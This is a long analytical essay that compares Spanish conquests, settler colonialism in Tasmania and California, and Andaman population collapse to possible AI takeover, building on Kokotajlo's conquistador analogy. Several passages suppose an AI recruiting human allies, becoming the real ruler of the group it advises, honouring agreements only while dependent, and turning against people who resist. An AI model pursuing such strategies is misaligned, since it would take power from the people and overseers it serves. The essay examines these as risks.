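*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the conquests to argue that an AI might not need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world, even if it started out in a laboratory with hardly any money or equipment. It describes three men who started with very little and took control of large regions within a few years: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the ports of the Indian Ocean. Daniel Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, and he relied on encyclopedia articles. He had never heard of Afonso when he began, but he predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third, and found Afonso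 by looking for one.

He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world despite four handicaps, and he applied each of them to AI:

1. It may have only a tiny share of the world's resources, because it can recruit. An AI might begin as an adviser to one group of humans and end up as their real ruler.
2. Its technology and cunning may be only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might not need new machines at all, just better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda.
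3. It may know very little at the start. Cortés had only heard rumours of a rich empire, and an AI that had broken out of its training environment could also learn as it went along.
4. It may be disunited. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him, and AIs might take over while competing fiercely with one another.

This scenario requires less capability than Yudkowsky's, in which the AI first acquires molecular nanotechnology. If Kokotajlo is right, a system well short of superintelligence could be dangerous.

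### The war in Mexico

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He had no legal authority to conquer Mexico. He destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat. The Aztec empire had several million subjects. Its dominant people, the Mexica, lived in Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000.

On the way inland, Cortés fought some local peoples and made alliances with others. His most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, who fought him before joining him and whose state the Mexica had never managed to conquer. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, where the emperor Moctezuma received him warily. Cortés soon took Moctezuma hostage in the palace and began to give orders through him.

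In the spring of 1520, a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's own landed to arrest him. He left some of his men to guard Moctezuma, marched to the coast, defeated the new force in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. While he was away, the men he had left behind massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city's people turned against them. Cortés returned and was besieged along with them. Moctezuma died (in Kokotajlo's account the Spaniards murdered him), and around the start of July the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala.

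Smallpox had arrived with the men sent to arrest Cortés. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* traces it to an enslaved African who had caught the disease, and reports that it reached Tenochtitlan within five months. It killed Cuitláhuac, who had succeeded Moctezuma, and one of the lords of Tlaxcala.

The final assault began in May 1521. By then, according to Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats for fighting on the lake and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city fell in August. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and claimed power over the whole region.

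On these figures, Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The army had grown from 500 to at least 81,000 in 25 months, doubling about every three months. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as mainly a matter of persuading people to obey you. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals change sides without a fight. One person who discussed the talk with him compared this to an epidemic. They suggested, and Kokotajlo agreed, that once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the amount he conquers may depend more on how much there is to conquer than on how large the advantage is.

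### Whose war was it?

Many historians would object to counting the whole army as Cortés's. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the conquests and complains that scholars have spent most of five centuries on the misleading question of how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of great empires. The books he reviews are about why so many different groups joined the fighting and what each hoped to gain.

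The best known of them, the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003, shows that black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Restall now thinks that even the phrase "native allies" gives the Spaniards too much credit, since local leaders often started the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another of the historians whom Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful to them, and some of the Mexica's former subjects were better off for a while after the victory.

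Restall also attacks what he calls the myth of completion, the belief that the Spaniards controlled the Americas soon after they arrived. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado against their neighbours, then rose against him, and rebelled again between 1533 and 1535. In Yucatán, the Spaniards had to rely on unstable alliances with local dynasties and never controlled the whole peninsula. Restall's general view was familiar enough that Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) faulted him for attacking myths that earlier historians had already taken apart.

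Several people made similar points to Kokotajlo online. One noted that the Spaniards at first didn't speak the local languages, so they ruled through the existing elites and collected tribute and labour through the existing systems. Direct control took a very long time to establish. Another thought it was wrong to speak of conquest at all, since the Spaniards had only brought down two unpopular empires with local help.

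Kokotajlo accepted most of the facts but still called it conquest. If Cortés didn't conquer the Aztecs, he argued, then Alexander didn't conquer Persia. For his purposes, a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come a century later. He worried that people might reach the same point with AI and no longer be able to remove it.

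This definition is reasonable, but the historians' work still changes what Kokotajlo's first lesson means. The five hundred Spaniards joined a conflict that was already going on, helped one side win, and then gained power over their own allies, rather than overpowering several million people by themselves. The last step is the most surprising, and Kokotajlo asks why an ambitious local ruler didn't instead gain power by playing the Spaniards off against one another. He has no firm answer. Two probable reasons are that ships kept bringing more Spaniards, and that epidemics kept killing the Tlaxcalans as well as the Mexica, while most Spaniards were immune.

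### Was disease necessary?

The essay's first readers, including Matthew Barnett, also raised disease as their main objection. They argued that American societies fell primarily because Europeans brought diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity, and that weapons and strategy mattered much less. Some scientists agree. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan to smallpox more than to any Spanish strategy. In response to the readers, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct.

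One of his arguments was that if a force faces an opponent 10,000 times its size, and disease destroys 90 per cent of the opponent's strength, the force is still outnumbered by 1,000 to 1, so its victory still needs explaining. But Barnett thought that a civilisation which had lost nine tenths of its people would barely be a civilisation, and that with its chain of command in ruins it would lose far more than nine tenths of its power.

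Kokotajlo and Barnett were both arguing about a figure of 90 per cent, which is roughly the toll of a whole century and too high for 1521. The smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of Mexico's native population, according to Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*. That lower toll helps Kokotajlo's arithmetic, but Barnett's point about leadership still holds, because the Mexica lost a new emperor in the middle of a war.

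Kokotajlo also argued that Cortés had been giving orders through Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived, and that the revolt that ended this might never have happened without the massacre at the festival. He therefore put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10 per cent, and possibly more than 50. But much of what we know about those months comes from Cortés's own letters, and because he had no permission to be there, he had a strong motive to tell the king that he was already in charge. Dyck complains that many histories of the conquest rework these letters without questioning them enough. One of the histories Kokotajlo read was by William Prescott, who wrote in the 1840s and is the Prescott in Dyck's title. Prescott did much to spread Cortés's version of events, so his history is a weak check on it.

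Peru doesn't settle the question either. Pizarro arrived there in 1532 with 168 soldiers, having already consulted Cortés. The Incas apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Their emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war, and he let Pizarro approach because Pizarro said he came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants, ruled through him for some months and then murdered him. Some of the Inca generals helped the Spaniards take the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the city. By then the Incas were catching up in technology. They captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, as R. Alan Covey describes in one of the books Dyck reviews. The last resistance ended in 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

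Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It reportedly killed 30 to 50 per cent of them in the late 1520s, although some areas, such as the coast of Peru, lost only about 10 per cent. It probably also helped to start the Inca civil war. We therefore can't tell from Peru what Pizarro's 168 men would have achieved against a healthy and united empire.

The Portuguese campaign is a better test, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. In 1506 Afonso helped the king of Portugal plan to capture the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had largely succeeded. He usually had about a thousand soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons, though his ships and armour were somewhat better. Like the Spanish in Mexico, he depended on local allies.

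But Afonso took only ports, while Cortés and Pizarro took empires, which Barnett attributed to the absence of disease in Afonso's case. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had wanted only ports and that his advantages were mostly at sea. He added that Europeans later conquered whole countries in Asia without the help of epidemics. At Plassey in 1757, for example, the East India Company defeated a much larger army in Bengal after persuading its commander to change sides. Barnett answered that Europe's technological lead had grown a great deal by the time Europeans conquered India.

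A small force could clearly seize valuable places far from home without the help of disease, but no one knows whether Cortés could have. Kokotajlo's conclusion still holds, mainly because he claims only that such conquests are *occasionally* possible. Asked after his talk about conquistadors who had failed, he estimated that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Alvarado failed even though he had a target. In 1534 he led an expedition from Guatemala to take the northern part of the Inca empire, lost many of his native conscripts in the snow of the Andes, and discovered that another Spaniard had got there first. We can't use the three famous victories to estimate how often a small force with a modest advantage succeeds, because they leave out these failures and aren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés.

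### How many people died

Because nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492, historians estimate the number from later censuses, tribute records, the remains of houses and the size of armies. Their estimates vary widely. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, without judging which were best, and added up every possible combination of one estimate per region. The median total was 60.5 million people, and half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Europe had 70 to 88 million people at the time.

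For 1600, they used a figure of about 6 million, which is the median of a few published estimates. This implies that the population fell by 90 per cent in 108 years:

T = 108 × ln 2 / ln(60.5/6) ≈ 32 years

Uncertainty about the starting number has a fairly small effect on the halving time, which is 37 years if the population in 1492 was 44.8 million and 29 years if it was 78.2 million. The figure for 1600 is less certain than the range suggests, because hardly anyone has published regional estimates for that period.

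Some regions declined much faster than the Americas as a whole:

| Region | Before | After | Decline | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 60.5 million in 1492 | 6 million in 1600 | 90% | 32 years |
| Inca heartland | 9 million in about 1532 | 670,000 in 1620 | 93% | 23 years |
| Central Mexico | 20 million in 1519 | 2.7 million in 1568 | 87% | 17 years |
| Caribbean | 300,000 to 500,000 in 1492 | 22,000 in 1570 | 93 to 96% | 17 to 21 years |

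The population figures come from Koch and colleagues' survey of earlier research. The starting figure for Mexico is the most disputed. Scholars who distrust the early tribute records estimate that all of Mexico had only 4.5 to 6 million people. If central Mexico had started with 6 million, its halving time would be about 43 years.

The vegetation provides some independent evidence that the collapse was very large. Koch and colleagues estimate that the people who died left about 56 million hectares of farmland behind. Trees that grew back there took carbon dioxide out of the air, and Antarctic ice shows that carbon dioxide fell in the late 1500s and early 1600s. Koch and colleagues couldn't account for the sixteenth-century carbon budget without this regrowth, though other scientists think a change in climate explains some of the vegetation evidence.

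### Which diseases killed them

Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to successive epidemics. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, and *Elimination and reemergence of measles in Mexico* dates the first documented measles outbreak there to 1531. Typhus, influenza and other diseases followed. A series of moderately deadly diseases can destroy a population. If eight diseases arrive in turn and each kills 30 per cent of the remaining people, about 6 per cent (0.7^8) survive them all.

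The two worst epidemics after 1520 are still a mystery. The Mexica called the disease *cocoliztli*, which means "pest" in their language, Nahuatl. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, give these estimates for the three great epidemics:

| Epidemic | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1519 to 1520 | 5 to 8 million |
| Cocoliztli, 1545 to 1548 | 5 to 15 million, up to 80% of the native population |
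| Cocoliztli, 1576 to 1578 | 2 to 2.5 million, about half of those remaining |

Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that cocoliztli wasn't a European disease. The king's former doctor, Francisco Hernández, watched people die of it in 1576 and described high fever, a black tongue and heavy bleeding from the nose, eyes and mouth. These symptoms don't match any European or African disease known to have been in Mexico then. The disease also largely spared the hot coasts, where a disease from overseas should have spread too. Tree rings show that Mexico was going through its worst drought in 600 years. The researchers suggest that a native virus spread among rodents crowding around the last food and water, and that when the rains returned, the rodents multiplied and carried it into fields and houses.

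DNA from the dead points to a different cause, enteric fever. *Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico* (2018) reports Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes it, in ten people from a cemetery in Oaxaca that is linked to the first cocoliztli epidemic. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* later reported the same lineage in one of the besieging soldiers. This fits with the disease having crossed the Atlantic, but the soldier lived a century after the epidemic, so his infection can't show in which direction it crossed.

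One cemetery can't establish what killed millions of people across the highlands, and the bacterium may not have been the only infection there. Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts*, still consider the evidence on cocoliztli inconclusive. They add that nobody has recovered a smallpox genome from any epidemic in the Americas, so even the evidence for smallpox comes from written descriptions. Guzmán-Solís, Villa-Islas and colleagues (2021), in *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, did find other viruses, African strains of hepatitis B and parvovirus, in four people buried in colonial Mexico City. Three had African ancestry and had probably come through the slave trade. The fourth was a Native American, so at least one of the imported viruses had spread.

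Scholars also disagree about why the epidemics were so deadly. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts two explanations. One, the "virgin soil" hypothesis, is that native people were especially vulnerable because their ancestors had never been exposed to these diseases. The other gives more weight to war, killing, poor sanitation and falling birth rates, with disease as one cause among several. Both can be partly true. When most of a village falls ill at once, few people are left to bring in the harvest or nurse the sick, and people who might have recovered in peacetime die.

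### What the conquerors wanted

The Spaniards came for gold, tribute and labour. Under the *encomienda* system, the crown granted a colonist the right to the tribute and work of a particular group of native people. The grant lost most of its value if they all died, so unlike settlers who want only land, the colonist had good reason to keep them alive.

This is exploitation, and in the opening table, exploited people stay alive by remaining useful. Usefulness gave native Mexicans very little protection. Acuna-Soto and colleagues describe encomienda workers as virtual slaves who were poorly fed, poorly clothed and greatly overworked on farms and in mines, and they think this treatment left them more vulnerable to cocoliztli. A colonist who overworked his people kept the profit, while whoever needed workers ten years later would bear some of the loss. The Spaniards could also replace native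 workers by buying enslaved Africans, who arrived in Mexico in particularly high numbers in the first decades of the colony.

Most of the deaths came from infections, which the Spaniards did not understand and could not have stopped. These deaths resemble harm from indifference because nobody intended them, but the two are different. The engineer in Hawking's story knows that his dam will drown the ants, and could spare them if he cared enough to build elsewhere. A Spaniard who cared deeply about native people, such as a missionary, could still infect them.

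We can't neatly divide the deaths between exploitation and accident. If cocoliztli was a native disease, the Spaniards didn't bring the infection that killed the most people, but they bear some of the blame for its effects because they had starved and exhausted many of its victims. The Spaniards also killed people deliberately, as in the massacre at the festival. Even so, Mexico and Peru are poor examples of the indifference model, because the conquerors cared a great deal, for selfish reasons, whether these people lived.

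### What could happen again with AI

The most worrying parallel is division among the people being conquered. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to join Cortés, because the Mexica were a real enemy and the Spaniards did help to defeat them. A company or government that was losing to a rival might hand power to an AI for equally sensible reasons. Kokotajlo imagines a struggle between humans who have AI advisers and humans who don't, in which the side with the advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge. Most of those doing the AI's work in such a struggle would be human, much as 99% of the soldiers on Cortés's side at Tenochtitlan were native.

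Division also protected some people. Cortés and Pizarro each gained an empire's obedience by capturing its ruler. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and they held out for much longer. A world with many independent centres of power might therefore give an AI more potential allies but be harder for it to take over completely.

The Spaniards honoured their treaties only while they needed their allies. Tlaxcala kept a favoured status under Spanish rule, so the betrayal wasn't total, but the Tlaxcalans, who had fought as partners, became subjects. Similarly, if an AI keeps its agreements while it depends on people, that doesn't show it will keep them later.

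People in central Mexico also lost control before most of them died. The population there fell by 17.3 million between 1519 and 1568, and smallpox accounts for at most 8 million of that. More than half of the decline came after the fall of Tenochtitlan. In Peru the order is less clear, because so many people had died before Pizarro arrived. The Mexican sequence suggests that a low death toll in the early years of an AI's rise should not reassure people much, because they might lose any chance to remove it before the deaths came.

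The epidemics have no natural counterpart in AI, because software doesn't carry germs. Barnett suggested that AI systems might use a pandemic to kill large numbers of people. But an AI that did this would be acting on purpose, out of hostility or to remove a rival, so the accidental deaths in Mexico would be a poor analogy. A closer parallel would be an AI that needed people but changed something they depended on without understanding the consequences. Hawking worried about AI's competence, but in the Americas more people died because of the colonisers' ignorance than because of their competence.

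The need for labour may not apply to AI either. The Spaniards always needed workers to run the mines and farms, but an AI might depend on people at first and then build machines to replace them.

Both sides were equally intelligent, so the conquests don't support the second species argument, but they show that dominance doesn't require greater intelligence. Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' better strategy and diplomacy to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, while the Mexica had never dealt with people from another continent. He suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the kind of advantage that experience gave Cortés. That is plausible, but these cases provide no evidence for it. People today also have the advantage of knowing about these conquests, whereas Atahualpa walked into an ambush without knowing that Moctezuma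 had already fallen for something similar.

### The answers on motive, speed and survival

The Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru to exploit them, and the diseases they accidentally spread made the harm much worse. These cases are therefore more relevant to an AI that wants something from people than to one that finds them in its way.

The Spanish took control much faster than the native population declined. Tenochtitlan fell 28 months after Cortés landed, and Pizarro captured Atahualpa within a year of arriving, though resistance continued for decades. The population of the Americas took about 32 years to halve, but the decline was much faster during some epidemics. If the first cocoliztli epidemic killed 80 per cent of Mexico's native people in three years, the population halved about every 16 months while it lasted.

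About one person in ten remained by 1600, and Mexico's population did not return to its earlier level until the twentieth century. The native peoples of Mexico and Peru survived, with their languages and many of their communities, and have millions of descendants. Those of the Caribbean came much closer to disappearing. The conquests are a strong precedent for mass death and disempowerment but a weak one for extinction. So many people survived partly because the conquerors wanted them alive.

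## Settlers who wanted land: Tasmania, California and the Andaman Islands

The Spaniards in Mexico wanted workers, which gave them a selfish reason to keep native people alive. The British, who began to colonise Tasmania in 1803, brought their own. Over the next 50 years they shipped at least 73,500 convicts to the island, many of whom became cheap labour for landowners. The landowners wanted grassland for their sheep and had little need for the labour of the Aboriginal people who lived there.

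A well-known 2006 essay by the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe centres on the difference between colonies that depended on native labour and settler colonies, where the newcomers mainly want land. Wolfe thought the settlers' main reason for getting rid of the inhabitants was to gain territory, and that race and religion were secondary. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is Settler Colonialism*, he says that native people can be eliminated by assimilation, which converts them into settlers, as well as by killing. He adds that the settlement of North America, on land taken from native people, was closely connected with the enslavement of Africans for their labour.

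An AI that could do all its own work with machines would be in much the same position as Tasmania's landowners, who had convicts to work for them. People could no longer protect themselves by being useful, and they would still be living on land the AI might want. Settler colonies are therefore a closer parallel to such an AI than Mexico is.

### Sheep on the hunting grounds

Nobody counted the Aboriginal Tasmanians in 1803, and later estimates run from under a thousand to 20,000. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements, 2013), which uses the colony's name until the 1850s, puts the number at around 3,500. The historian Lyndall Ryan uses 7,000 in *List of multiple killings of Aborigines in Tasmania*.

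Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, worked backwards from the survivors. They went through the records of people whom the government later moved to Flinders Island, added those who died on the way or never surrendered, and found at least 311 Aboriginal people alive in January 1831. Then they modelled what share of the original population would have survived until then:

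Original population = survivors ÷ share surviving

In their first model 8.08 per cent survive, so the original population is 311 ÷ 0.0808, or about 3,850. Two other models add the effects of a severe form of scabies, which colonists described from about 1816, and give about 6,800 and 10,100. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart lean towards the higher figures, partly because weapons usually cause only about a quarter of the deaths in a war. If colonists killed about 800 people, as one estimate suggests, the lowest starting figure would mean that killings made up at least half of the deaths.

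The first model also estimates the effect of each cause. Sexually transmitted diseases, which sealers had brought from the late 1790s, would have reduced births enough to leave only 70 per cent of the original population by 1830. Adding influenza and other lung diseases lowers this to 43 per cent, and adding the loss of land and the war over it lowers it to 8 per cent. The last step is the least certain, because the researchers adapted it from an estimate for New South Wales. But if it is roughly right, disease alone would have left several times as many people alive.

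The colonists took the best land first. Aboriginal Tasmanians had burned the country regularly for generations to keep it open, because fresh growth attracted the kangaroos and wallabies they hunted. Open grassland also suited sheep, and farmers didn't have to pay to clear it of trees. Colonists eventually moved nearly a million sheep onto prime grazing land, according to the National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line*. Other colonists occupied the river mouths and coasts, where Aboriginal people had hunted seals and seabirds and gathered shellfish for much of the fat in their diet.

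The earlier calculation about ants and roads assumed that builders take land at random. Settlers in Tasmania took a modest part of the island at first, but it was the part that Aboriginal Tasmanians relied on for food. An AI economy might also start with land that people have already developed, since it has flat ground, water and power lines.

The targets of Aboriginal attacks reflected hunger. Before 1815 Aboriginal people mainly attacked colonists who hunted kangaroos, and the hunters' dogs. Then they began to attack sheep, and after 1827 they raided many more huts, particularly for flour. Malnutrition also makes people sicker by weakening the immune system, so a farmer could contribute to Aboriginal deaths by grazing their land, even if he had never fired a gun.

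### From grazing to war

There was no general war for about 20 years. The first party of colonists had 49 people, and in 1815 the whole island still had fewer than 2,000 colonists. By 1824 it had 12,313, and in the interior white men outnumbered Aboriginal people by about six to one.

The Black War lasted from 1824 to 1831. Clements catalogued every violent incident he could find in the records. In eastern Tasmania, Aboriginal people made at least 833 attacks and killed or wounded 437 colonists. Colonists killed about 600 of the perhaps 1,000 Aboriginal people alive there in 1824. Most of the killers were convicts and former convicts acting on their own. They looked for campfires, crept up in the dark and fired at people who were asleep or had just woken.

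Land was the underlying cause, but Clements thinks sex did more to start the violence. There were very few white women on the frontier, and stockmen and sealers abducted Aboriginal women. By November 1830 only 74 Aboriginal people were left in the north-east, three of them women. At least 70 Aboriginal women, mostly from that region, were living with sealers. An AI would have no motive for this kind of exploitation.

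The killings at Cape Grim, in the north-west, had several motives. The Van Diemen's Land Company, whose board was in England, had come for pasture. In November 1827, according to Aboriginal accounts, its shepherds got some women into a hut, Aboriginal men objected, and one of them speared a shepherd in the thigh. The shepherds shot a man dead. His band then destroyed 118 of the company's ewes, driving some over a cliff. A few months later, four of the company's men caught an Aboriginal group gathering shellfish at the foot of a cliff and shot them from above. One of the four boasted of about 30 deaths, a figure Clements thinks is probably too high.

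Edward Curr, who ran the company's land and was also the local magistrate, did not investigate. The company had wanted the land for its grass, but in 1830, within three years of the first clash, Curr told the directors that his "whole and sole object was to kill" the inhabitants. He also admitted offering his men spirits for three heads.

The change affected people who had started out with some sympathy. John West, who published a history of the island in 1852, wrote that in the end "even the humane yielded to the general sentiment". Most landowners had never thought it was wrong to take the land. They blamed the violence on their convict servants, and as far as Clements can tell, they believed it.

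Historians still argue over whether to call this genocide, which in law depends on what the killers intended. Clements thinks the word fits neither the government nor the frontiersmen. Taylor disagrees in *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803-1876*. The dispute matters less for the comparison with AI than it does for Australia, since both sides accept that colonists who came for land nearly destroyed the people living on it.

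### Exile on Flinders Island

In 1830 the government sent a line of more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. In the same year George Augustus Robinson, a builder with strong religious views, set out with Aboriginal envoys to persuade those who remained to surrender. Most of the survivors eventually did. The government exiled them to small islands and then to Wybalenna, a mission on Flinders Island.

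The exiles had rations and medical care, and nobody was shooting at them. They still died faster than the population as a whole had died during the previous decades. From 1832 to 1841 there were 161 deaths at the mission, and only seven of the children born there reached their first birthday. Its population fell by an average of 17.4 per cent a year, which gives a halving time of:

T = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − 0.174) ≈ 3.6 years

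Lung disease was the main cause of death. By 1847 only 47 people were left, according to the University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country*, and the government moved them again.

The British declared the Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct in 1876, overlooking people outside the mission, and Wells repeated the mistake. In 1831 at least 25 Aboriginal women were living with sealers on Kangaroo Island and the islands of Bass Strait, and several had children. Others lived in settlers' households. Ryan describes the sealing community as the only group to have escaped government control. Their descendants live in Tasmania today, as Relli (2025) notes in *Colonialism in Tasmania, Australia*.

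Sealers had kidnapped many of the Aboriginal Tasmanian women who survived, and these women lived because the sealers wanted them alive. The government's mission was at least partly an attempt to protect Aboriginal people, but most of those it took in died there without descendants.

### California pays for the killing

California's native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. Disease, starvation and displacement caused many of the deaths, but the historian Benjamin Madley argues in History News Network's *It's time to acknowledge the genocide of California's Indians* that such a collapse was not inevitable. By coincidence, western chimpanzees also declined by 80% over 24 years, so the halving time is 10.3 years for both populations.

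The violence became more organised over time. UCLA's *An American Genocide*, a summary of Madley's book, describes a shift from vigilantes during the Gold Rush to a state-approved, taxpayer-funded system of killing. A state militia took over much of the killing, and the US Army then took over from the militia. In 1863 California's legislators allowed the state to raise another $600,000 to encourage men to enlist, according to an extract in Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*. Between 1846 and 1873 the army killed at least 1,688 to 3,741 native Californians.

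Even the higher number is only about 3 per cent of the fall in population. But the army was one killer among several, and violence also drove people away from their food. *Naming America's Own Genocide*, a review of the book in The Nation, reports Madley's main conclusion that elected officials designed the destruction and that sustaining it took decades of political will.

Some of the killers were mercenaries who hunted native people for pay. They didn't need to hate anyone, or even want the land, since somebody else had decided that the inhabitants were a problem. If an AI directed other systems or people to remove those in its way, most of those carrying out its orders could be just as detached.

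About 723,000 Native Americans live in California now, according to Newsweek, more than in any other state. Not all of them belong to Californian tribes, so the figure overstates how far the descendants of the 30,000 have recovered.

### Does indifference last once people fight back?

The ants in the dam story drown without fighting back, but Aboriginal Tasmanians speared sheep, burned huts and killed shepherds. Under the rule for telling motives apart, the early victims of the sheep runs died because of where they lived, which is indifference, and many later victims died because of what they might do, which is rivalry. The motive changed because leaving the inhabitants alone now meant losing sheep, huts and shepherds, not because the landowners had become greedier.

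This could happen even to an AI with no feelings. If it tries to take land and the people there sabotage its machines, it gains a practical reason to act against them. An AI that starts out indifferent might therefore not stay indifferent for long, and a forecast based only on its initial motive would underestimate the harm it might do.

Some of the violence in Tasmania came from emotions that an AI might not have. Frontiersmen were lonely, terrified and out for revenge, and they shot children who threatened nobody. Without those emotions, an AI could be less violent than the colonists, stopping when the sabotage stopped, or fencing people out if that took less effort than killing them. It could also be worse, because the colonists mostly waited until they were attacked, while a system good at prediction might foresee resistance and act first. We can't tell from the colonial cases which is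 more likely, because every coloniser in them had human emotions.

The weaker side would not necessarily have been safe if it had kept quiet. The Aboriginal people who surrendered still died at Wybalenna, and disease emptied the country west of the Huon River, far from the main fighting. Resistance brought on the organised violence, but peace would not have stopped the sheep from eating the grass or given anyone back the hunting grounds.

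### Two peoples of the Andaman Islands

The Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, come close to a natural experiment. After the Indian uprising of 1857, the British wanted a remote place to keep prisoners, and in 1858 they founded a penal settlement on South Andaman. The Great Andamanese lived around the settlement. Outsiders mostly left the Sentinelese alone on North Sentinel, another Andaman island, about the size of Manhattan.

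Minority Rights Group puts the number of Great Andamanese in 1858 at 4,800, while Indian Tribal Heritage's *Census 2011* gives 3,500. The population had fallen to 625 by 1901, and the censuses listed in doc.surf's *Great Andamanese peoples* show 90 in 1931 and 19 in 1961. From 1858 to 1961, the population halved on average every 13 or 14 years, depending on the starting figure.

Some Andaman Islanders died fighting the British early on, and disease caused most of the later deaths. The British had convicts, so they didn't need the islanders' labour, but they wanted peace around the prison. They captured some of the islanders and held them in "Andaman Homes". Scientific American's *The American Killed by Asian Islanders Hoped to Save Their Souls* explains that officials gave them alcohol and other things to create "artificial wants" that they could satisfy only by dealing peacefully with the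 British. Guards raped the women and gave them syphilis. According to Cultural Survival, more than 150 babies were born at the Andamanese Home, and none lived past the age of two.

Pneumonia arrived in 1868. According to The Hindu, a group of convicts from Madras brought measles in March 1877, and the children in the settlement's orphanage caught it first. Within a month the hospital had 100 cases. Many islanders had already fled into the jungle to avoid being confined in the hospital. As on Flinders Island, the authorities had gathered vulnerable people in one place, where they caught diseases from one another and from the staff.

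Other peoples of the islands met outsiders later and lost fewer people. The Onge of Little Andaman fell from about 600 in 1901 to about 100 in 1998, halving about every 37 years on average. Frontline (1998) described how settlers from the mainland had cleared their forest since the 1960s. The Jarawa suffered two deadly outbreaks of measles in the late 1990s and numbered 380 in 2011, according to D+C. By then the Great Andamanese had recovered slightly, to 44.

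Nobody has counted the Sentinelese up close. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) reports that they look extremely healthy from a distance. The group campaigns against contact, so it has an interest in this claim, but the Sentinelese have certainly survived. They have driven off visitors for at least 140 years. Indian officials tried to win them over with gifts from the 1960s to the late 1990s. In 1974 one party left a doll and a live pig on the beach. The Sentinelese speared both and shot a member of the film crew in the thigh. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had come to convert them.

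The Sentinelese's arrows would not stop a navy, but they have kept outsiders away because outsiders have little to gain from the island. Nobody has wanted to graze sheep there, and after about a century of refusals, governments could see that contact led to casualties and gained them nothing. Indian law now also keeps people away. Police arrested a would-be influencer who landed in 2025, and two men the Sentinelese killed in 2006 had been fishing there illegally. The Tasmanians fought at least as hard, but their resistance brought soldiers because wool growers badly wanted their land.

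India's treatment of the Shompen, who live in the rainforest of Great Nicobar, shows how much the value of the land matters. Like the Sentinelese, most Shompen reject contact, but their island has a site for a large port. The Indian government, which keeps boats away from North Sentinel, plans to build the port as part of a huge industrial project. Survival International warns that the project could wipe the Shompen out.

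This is encouraging for people facing an AI only if they live somewhere the AI has no use for. A single infection could also wipe out the Sentinelese, whether or not anyone wants their island, because they have had almost no chance to develop resistance to outside diseases.

### Growth after the crash

Some peoples have recovered quickly after their worst losses. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) used censuses of all 238 contacted indigenous societies known in Brazil. The usable data for the years just after contact covered 24 groups, with 67 measurements of population growth or decline between 1923 and 2010.

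The crash began before peaceful contact. Where an earlier estimate existed, typically from about 45 years before, the population had been 5.5 times as large as at contact. The 24 groups then lost another 43 per cent on average. They reached their lowest point about nine years after contact, though some began to grow much sooner. Where the records covered the crash itself, three quarters of the populations had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

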